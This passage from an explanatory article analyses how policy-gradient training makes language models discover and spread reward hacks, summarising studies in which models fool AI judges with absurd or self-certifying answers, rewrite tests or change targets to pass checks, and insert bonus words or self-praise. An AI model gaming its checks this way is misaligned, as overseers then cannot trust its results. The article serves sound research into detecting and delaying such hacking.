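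In practice, programs subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward so far. The difference is called the advantage, and it is positive for rollouts that beat the baseline and negative for the rest. Because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the average update, but it makes individual updates much less noisy. Without a baseline, a checker that gives 0.5 to code that compiles but fails would reinforce every such answer in the batch.

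### What PPO and GRPO change

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) takes several small steps on each batch of rollouts. It stops pushing a sampled token's probability once that probability has changed by more than a set limit since sampling, commonly 20%. A token sampled at a probability of 0.01 therefore gets no further push upward from that batch after it passes 0.012.

PPO also trains a critic, the value network, to predict the final reward from the text written so far. Its predictions serve as the baseline and, unlike those of the robot arm's critic, pass no gradient into the output. The value network can still mislead training, because PPO usually uses later predictions in place of part of the reward. If the predicted reward rises sharply after a token, PPO can reinforce that token even though the rollout earns nothing. But this can happen only to tokens the policy has sampled.

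GRPO does without a value network and calculates each rollout's advantage from the rewards of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Both methods reweight the terms and limit the step size, but neither adds a term for an output that was not sampled.

### Testing the premises

The argument that a policy gradient cannot find an exploit by itself has three premises and a conclusion:

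1. The update is a sum over sampled rollouts.
2. Each term changes the probability of its own rollout.
3. The reward enters only as a weight on a term.
4. So an exploit that is absent from the samples gets no direct reinforcement.

The part of the update that depends on reward is a sum over sampled rollouts. Many training programs also add a penalty for drifting from the original model or a bonus for varied output, and these terms produce gradients even when every reward is zero. They contain no information about which outputs the checker would reward more than they deserve.

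The source of the samples also matters. Developers sometimes train on old rollouts or on demonstrations from people or other models, and these can contain exploits that the current policy would almost never produce. Suppose the policy would produce an exploit once in a million rollouts, and developers train it on recordings of another model that produces the exploit one time in ten. The standard correction multiplies each recorded rollout's weight by the ratio of the policy's probability of producing it to the other model's, which is 0.00001 for the exploit. This offsets the exploit's greater frequency in the recordings, so the average update is the same as if the policy had generated the rollouts itself. If developers leave out the correction, each recording counts in full, and the training is close to supervised training on demonstrations of the exploit. The claim that a policy gradient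 reinforces only what was sampled therefore holds only if "sampled" includes rollouts from any source.

Each term changes the probability of its own rollout, but it also changes the probabilities of other outputs, because all outputs share the same parameters. Updates on other outputs can therefore make an exploit more likely as a side effect, which is why the conclusion needs the word "direct".

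Reward enters only as a weight when it comes from a test suite, or from an AI judge if the program uses only the judge's score. This is not true for image generators trained through a differentiable reward model, as the previous section described. Some methods score each step of a rollout instead of giving one score at the end. This provides many more weights, but they all apply to steps that the policy took.

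The conclusion also leaves unclear what counts as the same exploit. The policy will almost never produce the same long rollout twice, so if "absent" referred to exact strings, nearly everything would be absent. An exploit's propensity, the probability that the policy produces it when sampled, therefore has to be the total probability of all the strings that would carry it out. If an exploit takes three unusual moves, each with a probability of 0.01, its propensity is one in a million. If the first move earns some reward by itself and its probability rises to 0.5, the exploit's propensity rises to one in 20,000, even though no rollout has yet contained all three moves.

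### Training with no successes

Prompts that a model never gets right can test the argument, since the mathematics is the same for honest solutions and exploits. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find paths in star-shaped graphs. The prompt lists which nodes are connected, and the model must give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. With three branches of three nodes each, the model succeeded about 20% of the time before training, and it learned the task with all four reinforcement learning methods tested. With ten branches of ten nodes each, it never succeeded, and none of the four methods raised its success rate above zero.

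One of the four was Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. The other three were meant to work when rewards are scarce. VinePPO, for example, starts new rollouts from the middle of an answer and scores each step by how much it changes the rollouts' success rate. None of the rollouts succeeded, so every step scored zero.

Another method, Rewarding Progress, scores each step by how much it would help a different policy, the prover, finish the task. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. Roughly half of the steps had a nonzero advantage, but the trained model still never solved a hard graph, and its answers often collapsed into repeated characters or words. They suspect that the provers were too unlike the model being trained. The provers' correct paths only changed how steps in the model's own failed attempts were weighted, and were never added to the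 batch as rollouts to reinforce.

Training did work when half of the training set was made up of easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes. The model could solve some of these from the start, and it went on to solve the hard ones with no change to the algorithm. When the easier graphs had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. When the branches had only two nodes, it learned to look the answer up in the list. Neither strategy helped with the hard graphs.

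The weaker of the two provers had trained only on the five-by-five graphs, yet it solved about 65% of the hard ones without ever having earned a reward on one. The updates had evidently reinforced a way of searching that also worked on the hard graphs. So if a model never samples a success on a task, training can't reinforce success there directly, but rewards on related tasks can still raise its success rate above zero. This was one small model on an artificial task, and it doesn't show how often rewards on other tasks would make an exploit more likely in the same way.

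### Weak pushes without any noise

Even a program that could calculate ∇J exactly would not move directly toward rare exploits, so sampling only partly explains the difficulty with them, though people often treat it as the whole explanation.

Imagine a policy that is just a table, with one adjustable number, called a logit, for each complete output. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact derivative of the mean reward with respect to one output's logit. If the output has probability p and reward r, the derivative is

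p(r − J).

Suppose J is 0.2 and the exploit earns 1. At p = 0.2, the derivative is 0.16. At p = one in a million, it is 0.0000008, which is 200,000 times smaller. With a step size of 1 and nothing else changing, exact gradient ascent would take about 625,000 steps to double the exploit's probability. The derivative is small because the mean reward hardly depends on an output that almost never occurs.

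The strength of reinforcement also depends on the factor r − J. As the model gets better at the real task, J rises, so an exploit that earns no more reward than an honest solution is reinforced less. At J = 0.9, the reinforcement is an eighth of what it was at J = 0.2. Wu and Tang's results fit this, since Phi-4-mini started using the test-rewriting exploit on harder problems and kept solving the easier ones honestly.

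Rare outputs also compete with more common ones. In one example from Mei and colleagues, three outputs have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The mean reward, J, is 0.149. The formula gives the best output a push of about 0.0085 and the second-best a push of 0.0376, more than four times as much. Once the second-best output dominates, J is close to 0.9 and the best one gains only 0.1 × p per step. An exploit with a slightly higher reward than honest work can therefore stay rare for a long time if honest work started out more common. If the exploit starts at 0.05 and honest work at 0.01, the exploit gets the larger push.

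Mei and colleagues prove that in a table like this, exact gradient ascent eventually reaches the best output from any starting point. After t steps, the shortfall in mean reward is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the best output's lowest probability at any time during training. If c is one in a million, the theorem guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after 10 trillion steps. This is a worst-case bound, and in the simple example above a few million steps would probably be enough.

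This is close to the best available support for the idea that a model will exploit any flaw if training goes on long enough. But it depends on exact gradients, unlimited time and a separate parameter for every output, and a language model in training has none of these.

*Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2024) gives an example without separate parameters. A simulated car starts in the shallower of two valleys and earns more reward the lower it is. One policy parameter sets how hard the car steers towards the deeper valley, and the other sets how much random variation the policy adds. The return peaks at 71.8 for a policy that crosses the hill and at 62.2 for one that doesn't. At the lower peak the exact gradient is zero, so training without noise would leave the policy there.

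Developers often add a bonus for varied behaviour to avoid such traps. Bolland and colleagues distinguish two ways this can help. The bonus can smooth the objective, which removes the lower peak in the car example, and it can make an update estimated from samples more likely to go in a useful direction. Smoothing would help even if the gradient were exact, while the second effect matters only because training relies on samples. If the bonus is too large, the policy that maximises reward plus bonus is no longer the one that maximises reward.

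### How often a rare exploit turns up

On average, the sampled update equals the exact one, but the exploit's logit changes mostly on the rare steps that sample it. In the table policy with J at 0.2 and one rollout per step, sampling the exploit raises its logit by about 0.8, which multiplies its probability by 2.2. On every other step, the logit barely moves. An increase of 0.8 once in a million steps averages 0.0000008 per step, the same as the exact update.

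One lucky rollout is not enough to establish the exploit in this model. Its probability is now 2.2 in a million, so it will take about 450,000 more rollouts on average to appear again. In a real network it might reappear sooner, because reinforcing one version of a trick can also raise the probability of similar versions. But it might take longer if thousands of updates on other outputs undo the change in the meantime.

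An exploit with propensity p appears at least once in N rollouts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. A modest run might have 256 rollouts per step for 300 steps, or 76,800 in all. The last column of the table is for a run 100 times as large.

| Propensity | Expected appearances in 76,800 rollouts | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least one in 7.68 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.7 | 99.95% | Almost 100% |
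| 1 in 100,000 | 0.77 | 54% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.077 | 7% | 99.95% |

The range of propensities between "almost certain" and "unlikely" is narrow. It spans a factor of 100 in the smaller run, and the whole range is 100 times lower in the larger run. A 95% chance of seeing an exploit takes about 3/p rollouts, where p is the propensity per rollout. Finding no exploit in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence about a run with 100 times as many samples. Two models can also behave quite differently in the same flawed environment because of a difference in propensity that a few thousand test prompts would not detect.

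To be reinforced, an exploit must be sampled and must also earn a reward. Its exposure is the expected number of rewarded samples per training step, which is the number of samples times the propensity times the share of attempts the checker accepts. At a propensity of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 256 contains 0.0256 attempts on average. If the checker accepts half of them, it rewards the exploit about once every 78 steps. Wu and Tang's models at first had a high propensity to rewrite the tests but low exposure, because most attempts failed.

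These figures assume that propensity stays the same throughout the run, but every update changes the policy. If training concentrates probability on a few ways of answering, an exploit that began at 1 in 10,000 may soon become far less likely, in which case most of the chances to sample it come early. Some sampling software also discards the least likely tokens at each step, so any exploit that needs one of those tokens has a propensity of exactly zero.

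### What one group contributes

In GRPO, the effect of a rewarded exploit also depends on the other rollouts in its group. Take a group of eight and a checker that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If only the exploit passes, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.354, so the exploit's advantage is 0.875/0.354, or about 2.47. The seven failures get about −0.35 each. If six of the eight pass, each of the six gets about 0.54, whether it solved the problem or cheated. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero. (These numbers use the standard deviation with n − 1 in the denominator. With n, they would be 2.65 and 0.58.)

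A lone exploit among failures therefore gets more than four times the weight of one among mostly honest successes, and an exploit alongside seven honest successes gets no weight. This means that sampling an exploit reinforces it most on hard problems, where the other attempts usually fail. The effect comes from the r − J factor, and dividing by the standard deviation strengthens it.

Because of the division, when one rollout's reward differs from the rest, the size of the gap has almost no effect on its advantage in GRPO. In the earlier example with Wu and Tang's rewards, seven rollouts earned 0.5 and the eighth earned 3.5, and the eighth's advantage is also 2.47. It would still be about 2.47 if the eighth had earned 0.51. A judge's slight bias towards an answer can therefore count for as much as the gap between broken and working code. The size of the gap does matter in Dr. GRPO, which leaves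 out the division.

Groups with equal rewards are common when a checker only passes or fails an answer. The appendix to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a prompt with no correct rollout contributes no gradient under REINFORCE, GRPO or two related methods, one of them the paper's own MaxRL. MaxRL makes better use of rare successes by giving more weight to hard prompts. In tests on mazes and school mathematics problems, it left the model with at least one correct rollout on a larger share of the training prompts than GRPO did.

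A judge that gives finely graded scores rarely produces ties, so almost every group of samples leads to an update. The policy can also learn to exploit such a judge gradually. If slightly more flattering answers score slightly higher, the policy can move towards flattery through small variations it already produces. Each step still has to appear in the samples, but it is close to the one before. If a test suite gives no reward for a partial exploit, the policy can't learn the exploit gradually in this way.

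### Does a model have to explore before it learns to seek reward?

The same point about sampling is central to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches models to pursue reward for its own sake. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay on policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, argues that in general it doesn't. On Turner's account, reward strengthens the behaviour and thinking that led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin while thinking about rubbish and bins, it gets better at thinking about them. It can start planning around reward only if some of its decisions already involved thoughts about reward, which the update could then strengthen.

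Some theorems guarantee convergence to the behaviour with the highest reward. Turner replies that they assume an agent that tries everything, and that a real machine that did so would soon destroy itself. He accepts that a robot that pressed its own reward button by chance would become more likely to press it again, and he advises keeping the button out of its reach until it can understand the effects. His argument is therefore largely about exploration.

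Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in a comment under the essay. He argued that a policy that chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more than one that merely tries to do the task, so he expected gradient descent to favour it over time. In a later comment, he said that incomplete exploration could prevent this only if reward and task matched perfectly in practice, which he thought an extremely strong condition. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that with real human feedback, a model can almost always do slightly better by working out what the human will rate highly. On this view, ordinary samples already include cases where reward and task differ, so training doesn't need any special exploration to find them. Christiano also mentioned GPT-3, which learned to use the meanings of words although nothing in the network did so at the start.

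Turner answered that GPT-3's supervised training provided exact gradients towards the desired output, which reinforcement learning doesn't do. He described an agent that has learned to collect raspberries and then comes to a maze containing a blueberry that gives 100 times the reward. If the agent never enters the maze, no update will push it towards blueberries. If it understood its own training, it might even stay out deliberately, to avoid becoming an agent that wants blueberries. Steve Byrnes, another commenter, compared this to a person who avoids addictive drugs. Jacob Cannell thought such deliberate avoidance implausible, because an agent with the foresight to predict the update would also predict the larger reward and go for it.

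Turner is right about outputs, because the estimator has no term for a maze the agent never entered, however large the reward inside. But his raspberry collector would need very good control over its behaviour to stay out for a whole run. If it went in once every 10,000 episodes on average, it would go in about eight times in a run of 76,800. Its rate would have to be around one in a million episodes for it to have a 93% chance of avoiding the blueberry altogether.

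Christiano's point still holds inside the network. The factor ∇log π(y) is an exact derivative with respect to every parameter, so it includes any change that would make the sampled output more probable, even in parts of the network that did little to produce it. This is how the leaked input z in the previous section gained influence from a starting weight of zero. Similarly, if some answers happen to please a rater for reasons unrelated to the task, the update can strengthen features that track the rater's tastes, even though no reasoning about the rater produced those answers. Training can therefore build a way of thinking that the policy never tried, although the policy still has to explore outputs. In November 2022, Turner corrected a closely related claim in his essay, that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, with a note saying that this is "not true in general".

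Only some gaps between reward and task show up in ordinary samples. If one rollout in ten earns a little extra reward for an error the rater missed, a batch of 256 contains about 26 such rollouts, and Christiano's argument applies in full. It doesn't apply to an exploit that takes a long and unlikely sequence of actions, because in most runs of that size a one-in-a-million exploit never appears.

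The argument also doesn't show that a model will come to seek reward in general. Training on the same rollouts also reinforces flattery, confident wording or whatever else accompanied the higher scores. As Turner points out, if an agent earns reward only for reaching a goal that is also the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

Turner says in his essay that he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. This gap matters more for language models than for robots, because a pretrained language model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and ways to cheat on tests. It may write about them in its first rollouts, and if those rollouts score well, a policy gradient will reinforce them from the first update.

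## Experiments on which loopholes a policy learns

When a training setup has several flaws, the first exploit to spread should usually be the one with the highest exposure (expected rewarded samples per step) at the start of the run. Lyu and colleagues tested this prediction on AI judges. Other groups have measured how long an exploit takes to spread and what makes it spread sooner.

### Predicting the first exploit

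Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The only reward came from a judge, a second language model that compared each answer with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept absurd answers, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The researchers took 14 such patterns from earlier work and measured how often each of seven judges accepted a typical example of each pattern on 471 problems. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted "{" on 63% of the problems, while xVerify-0.5B-I accepted each pattern on at most 0.4%.

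Without intervention, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers fitted any of the 14 patterns. At that rate, even a judge that accepted every exploit would reward fewer than 0.03 exploits on average in a training step of 256 answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the policy's propensity to produce each pattern before reinforcement learning. They took 2,000 of its own correct answers, replaced some with exploits, and fine-tuned it on the result. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three starting policies so that every pattern had each share once. In an ordinary model, propensity and acceptance might be correlated, for example if judges tend to accept formats that the policy also favours. The rotation removed that correlation because a pattern's share did not depend on how often a judge accepted it.

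The group sampled each starting policy to measure the resulting propensities, multiplied them by the acceptance rates, and recorded the predictions before training. The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. The group used four judges in 24 of them and three other judges in nine, and the remaining three runs were controls with no seeding. A pattern counted as exploited once the rate of wrong answers of that kind accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations.

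The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of propensity and acceptance rate. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs, it had the highest value on neither measure. The 12 runs are not fully independent because they began from three starting policies.

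Acceptance alone was a better guide to the broader question of whether a run will exploit a pattern at all. If we pick at random one pattern that a run exploited and one that a run didn't from the 24 core runs, exposure is higher for the exploited pattern 97.4% of the time, acceptance 93.7% and propensity 84.7%. The assumption that less accurate judges are easier to exploit did worse than chance. R1-Distill-Verifier is more accurate than the model its developers built it from (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems the policy exploited it in all three runs and the other model in only one.

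Exposure also predicted when the policy began exploiting a pattern. Patterns were rewarded between 234 and 804 times before they counted as exploited, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time this took. The fitted formula predicts that exploitation begins at about step 91 for an exposure of 3 rewarded answers per step and at about step 45 for an exposure of 6.

### Tests with two patterns or a patched judge

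Exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than we would expect in ordinary data. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more experiments with only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure would favour one pattern and either acceptance or propensity would favour the other.

In one run, for instance, the policy claimed in 2.13% of its answers that its "advanced algorithms" had shown the answer to be correct, and the judge accepted 61% of these claims. In another 0.59% of answers, the policy gave a vague explanation of why the answer was correct, and the judge accepted 90% of those. With 256 answers per step, the exposures are 3.3 and 1.4 accepted answers per step. The first pattern should therefore spread first, even though the judge accepted the second at a higher rate, and it did.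 The pattern with the higher exposure spread first in all six runs. Onset also fell within the predicted range each time, but the ranges were wide (steps 44 to 153 in this run, with onset at step 60), and onset always came before the middle of the range.

Lyu and colleagues imitated developers patching a judge in four other runs, which repeated earlier runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the same pattern won as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the previous winner, and another pattern took its place. The first exploit appeared only 10 steps later than before in one of these runs and 20 in the other. Exposure predicted the winner in three of the four runs, while acceptance alone predicted it in none.

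Exposure predicted the wrong winner in only one run, where it ranked answers that imitated a system message highest. The judge accepted 30% of these answers, barely more than the 26% it accepted from the starting policy overall. Exposure doesn't account for the mean reward, so it overrated this pattern. Lyu and colleagues also calculated a score that subtracts the mean, which separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did (99.3% against 97.4%) but also predicted the wrong winner in that run.

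### Hard problems and later takeovers

The mean reward also explains why problem difficulty had the largest effect in the study. Lyu and colleagues sorted the problems by how often the original policy solved them in eight attempts, calling those it solved once or twice hard and those it solved five to seven times easy. In each of twelve pairs of runs, the only difference was which set the policy trained on. The policy exploited the judge in seven of the twelve runs on hard problems. It never did so on easy problems, even though some patterns there had exposures of up to 9.4, about five times the lowest exposure at which a pattern spread on hard problems.

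Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and more than 60% of answers to easy ones. Under GRPO's advantage formula, a rewarded exploit therefore received about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one. The hard and easy problems also came from different collections, so difficulty may not be the whole cause, but the gap was about the same when Lyu and colleagues compared problems from a single collection.

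Exposure at the start predicts only which exploit comes first. In four of the two-pattern runs, the judge accepted the pattern that came first less often than the other one. In three of these four, the other pattern appeared 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by the end. In the example, the judge accepts the more common pattern 61% of the time and the other 90%. At the start, it accepts about 22% of all answers, so both patterns do better than average, and the more common one is rewarded more often because it appears more often. Once that pattern fills nearly every group, the average rises to close to 61%. The more common pattern then no longer has an advantage, while the other still beats the average by 29 points.

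The second pattern can take over only if the policy still produces it. In the example run, the policy had stopped producing it by then, so the first pattern stayed. The starting policy's habits therefore have the most influence early in training, while the reward has more influence later, but only over the exploits the policy still produces.

### Runs without seeded exploits

In the three control runs, the policy did not learn to exploit the judge, even though it was the easiest one to fool. In a separate unseeded run against R1-Distill-Verifier, only 5 of 76,800 answers matched any of the 14 patterns, so the judge could have rewarded an exploit at most five times. In the seeded runs, the policy needed hundreds of rewards to learn a pattern.

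A longer run might have ended differently. For an exposure of 0.03, the timing formula gives an onset after about 10,000 steps. That extrapolates far beyond the data, and the propensity could easily rise or fall before then.

As expected, patterns seeded at higher doses spread more often. In the core runs, none spread at 0.3%, 2 of 112 spread at 1.2%, and 7 of 112 spread at 4.0%. A trend test gave p = 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, but it had little power because only four of the 14 patterns ever spread in these runs. The rotation is better evidence that propensity has a causal effect, since different patterns spread under the same judge when their doses changed.

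### Exploits that arrive with the training data

Fine-tuning data can also contain exploits that nobody put there on purpose. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 to reach 57. The model returns one file with the numbers, the target and its answer, and another with the test. It can edit both, so it can cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test. A separate check, not used in training, shows whether the answer solves the original problem.

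With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to cheat and the other six got better at the game. Khalifa and colleagues then added a common first stage, fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. When o4-mini couldn't find an answer, it sometimes rewrote the test. The group kept every solution that passed the test, as developers often do, and about 1.2% of the 15,599 they kept were cheats.

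After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. But once reinforcement learning began, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to cheat before, reached peak cheating rates of 80% to 90%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

To test whether fine-tuning itself made the models more prone to cheat, regardless of what the examples contained, Khalifa and colleagues removed the roughly 190 cheating examples from the data and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model learned to solve about 78% of the problems. This is strong evidence that the cheats in the data caused the later hacking in this model.

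The paper also reports an experiment on smaller models in which cheats made up 5%, 10% or 20% of 2,000 examples. Hacking began latest at 5% in all three models. The paper concludes that the proportion of cheats matters, in contrast to earlier work on data poisoning in which a fixed number of bad examples was enough whatever the size of the dataset. But the experiment can't separate the effect of proportion from the effect of number, because the total was fixed at 2,000 and the number of cheats rose from 100 to 200 to 400 along with the proportion.

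The kind of cheating also matched the examples a model had seen. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's cheats during fine-tuning, rewrote the test in almost every hack. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead. In one rollout, it tried several sums without reaching 57, then set the target to 175, the result of its last attempt. These are different models, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole contrast, but the contrast is what we would expect if reinforcement learning amplifies whichever exploit the policy already produces.

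### How soon hacking takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when hacking becomes common during a training run, rather than which exploit the model learns. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on LeetCode problems in 325 runs. In 305 of the runs, the model could supply its own test function, as in Wu and Tang's experiment. In the other 20, a program could earn full reward by passing only the examples printed in the prompt.

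The researchers call the combination of starting model, problem order, learning rate and number of rollouts a recipe. Onset varied a good deal between recipes and between random seeds within a recipe, so they built a simulator that predicts a range of onsets for a recipe before training.

The simulator replaces the language model with stored probabilities that a rollout on each problem will be correct, a hack or something else. These probabilities start at rates measured before training. At each step, the simulator draws random outcomes for the scheduled problems and weights each one by its reward relative to the other outcomes on the same problem, as GRPO does. It then updates the probabilities for every problem, using update sizes taken from real runs.

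Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and predicted the onset for eight recipes with the larger one. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. One recipe, with a low learning rate, had an error of exactly zero. This is probably because neither the real nor the simulated runs reached half before training ended, and the method records the last step as the onset in such cases. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9%.

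For comparison, the researchers split ten real runs of each recipe into two groups of five and used the median of one group to predict the median of the other. These predictions were off by 23.5% on average. The simulator did better partly because it could repeat each recipe 100 times, whereas five real runs give a noisy estimate. Its predictions of unusually early onsets were only slightly better than those from real runs. The simulator's accuracy shows that a sample-then-update process is a workable description of these runs, but it doesn't prove the details are right, because the simulator has fitted parameters for every problem.

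Hacking could take over sooner when the policy produced more rollouts for each problem. Deng and colleagues attribute this to a rare hack having more chances to appear. But they measured onset in training steps, and a run with four times as many rollouts per step could reach onset in half the steps and still use twice as many rollouts.

Training on the easiest problems first, a common choice, also led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. The paper suggests that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct rollouts remain to compete with the hacks. Lyu's results on hard problems support that explanation.

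Deng and colleagues used the simulator to pick four problem orders designed to delay hacking. In real training, hacking took over 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones, though the flaw and the starting policy were the same. The comparison probably overstates the new orders' advantage somewhat, because one of the standard orders put the problems most prone to hacking first and another was the easy-first order.

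### Does the starting frequency predict onset?

Deng and colleagues also found that a policy that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach onset than one that hacked less. They conclude that the initial hacking rate does not determine when hacking takes over. This seems to conflict with Lyu's finding that propensity and acceptance predict which exploit comes first.

Lyu and colleagues compared patterns within a single run, where the problems, learning rate and number of rollouts are the same for every pattern. Anything that speeds up or slows down the whole run affects all the patterns, so it has much less effect on their order. Deng and colleagues compared whole runs, in which all these conditions could differ. Comparing Lyu's hard runs with the easy ones would give results much like Deng's, because patterns with high exposure never spread on easy problems, while patterns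 with much lower exposure did spread on hard ones.

The two groups also measured hacking at the start of training differently. Exposure counts only exploits that earn a reward. Deng's hacking rate also counts failed attempts, such as a rollout that writes a rigged test function but whose code fails anyway. A policy can therefore have a high hacking rate and low exposure, as Wu and Tang's models did at first. This may explain some of the cases where a higher hacking rate went with a later onset.

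Starting frequency is still informative when other conditions stay the same. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a post by Jessica Li, describes experiments in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote stories about an ancient forest and was rewarded for using a particular word that the prompt didn't mention. Each run had 100 steps, with 128 stories per step.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
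|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Rarer words took longer in every case. The post concludes that rarity delays a hack but doesn't prevent it. The data support this only down to the rarest word tested, "Tuesday". At a frequency of 0.16%, it would appear about once every five steps, often enough for training to reinforce it. Lyu's unseeded policy produced its exploits about 25 times less often than that. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1 in 640, which suggests that "Tuesday" appeared once in a sample of 640 stories. If so, its true frequency could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

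In another Prime Intellect experiment, how quickly the model learned to exploit a hidden bonus depended on the rest of the reward. The model wrote short texts that had to meet requirements such as using no commas, and it earned the bonus for using the word "silver". Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the bonus the same but changed how the requirements counted. When the model earned credit only for meeting all of them, which it almost never did, "silver" appeared in half the texts by step 38. When only the easiest requirement counted, and the model always met it, this took 47 steps. With seven requirements and partial credit for each, it took 77.

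If every text gets the same task score, only the bonus distinguishes one text from another, so it determines the whole update. With partial credit, the texts also differ in task score, and these differences compete with the bonus. The post gives only one figure for each setting, and SimHack's repeated runs show that onset can vary considerably by chance. A gap like the one between 47 and 51 steps (the figure when any one requirement was enough) therefore means little, but the gap between 38 and 77 is more convincing. Lyu and colleagues report that CATCH, a testbed for hacking in coding tasks, similarly found that both initial propensity and the difficulty of earning reward affect when hacking emerges.

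Prime Intellect tried to prevent the hack by banning the letter "v", which "silver" contains, but the ban had the opposite effect. It made the task harder to do well, the task score stopped improving, and the bonus came to dominate training. Telling the model not to write about metals also made the hack appear sooner, at step 41 instead of step 64, and at step 53 instead of step 66 in a larger model with 3 billion parameters. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made the model more likely to produce "silver", which would be an increase in propensity.

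### Exploits that go along with good answers

A feature can also spread because it tends to appear in answers that are good for other reasons. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed for studying judges that score open-ended answers against a list of criteria. One judge scores the answer as usual, and a second adds 0.5 if it detects a chosen feature. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout. Wang's group trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of tasks, one for instruction following and one for health.

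Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, and its onset ranged from step 68 for blessings in health answers to step 478 for self-praise in the instruction tasks. Onset was the step at which the bonus was making the total reward diverge from the ordinary score and the feature was common among high-scoring answers.

To explain the differences in timing, Wang and colleagues compared how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. They used an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers and below 1 if it is less common.

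| Onset of hacking | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|
| Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Step 478 | 0.53 |

The policy generally learned features earlier when they correlated with success. This makes sense because the update reinforces whatever accompanies a high score. When a feature appears mostly in bad answers, their low scores offset part of the bonus. Counting how often the policy receives the bonus doesn't capture this effect.

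But there were only six runs, and the two with the latest onsets both involved self-praise, which may have been rare at the start. Wang and colleagues say rarity is probably why blessings never took hold in the instruction tasks and the fixed layout never did in the health tasks. An experiment that seeded features at equal rates, as Lyu's did with exploits, could separate the two explanations.

CHERRL also separates how soon an exploit appears from how fast it then spreads. In most runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. The fixed layout spread much more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and its pace hardly changed when the researchers varied the bonus between 0.3 and 1.0. When they directly asked the model to produce each feature, it succeeded 66% of the time with the layout and at least 95% of the time with the others. If the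 model often fails to carry out an exploit, it earns the bonus on fewer attempts, however large the bonus is.

### Effects on other problems

Rewarding a hack on one problem can make hacking more common on others. SimHack's simulator models this effect with a number, fitted for each problem, that measures how strongly a hack on that problem raises the hacking rate on others. Deng and colleagues ranked the problems by this number, and the top one asks how many ways there are to colour a grid. In the example they show, the model's program returned memorised answers for three grid sizes, including 580,986 for a five-by-five grid, and zero for everything else.

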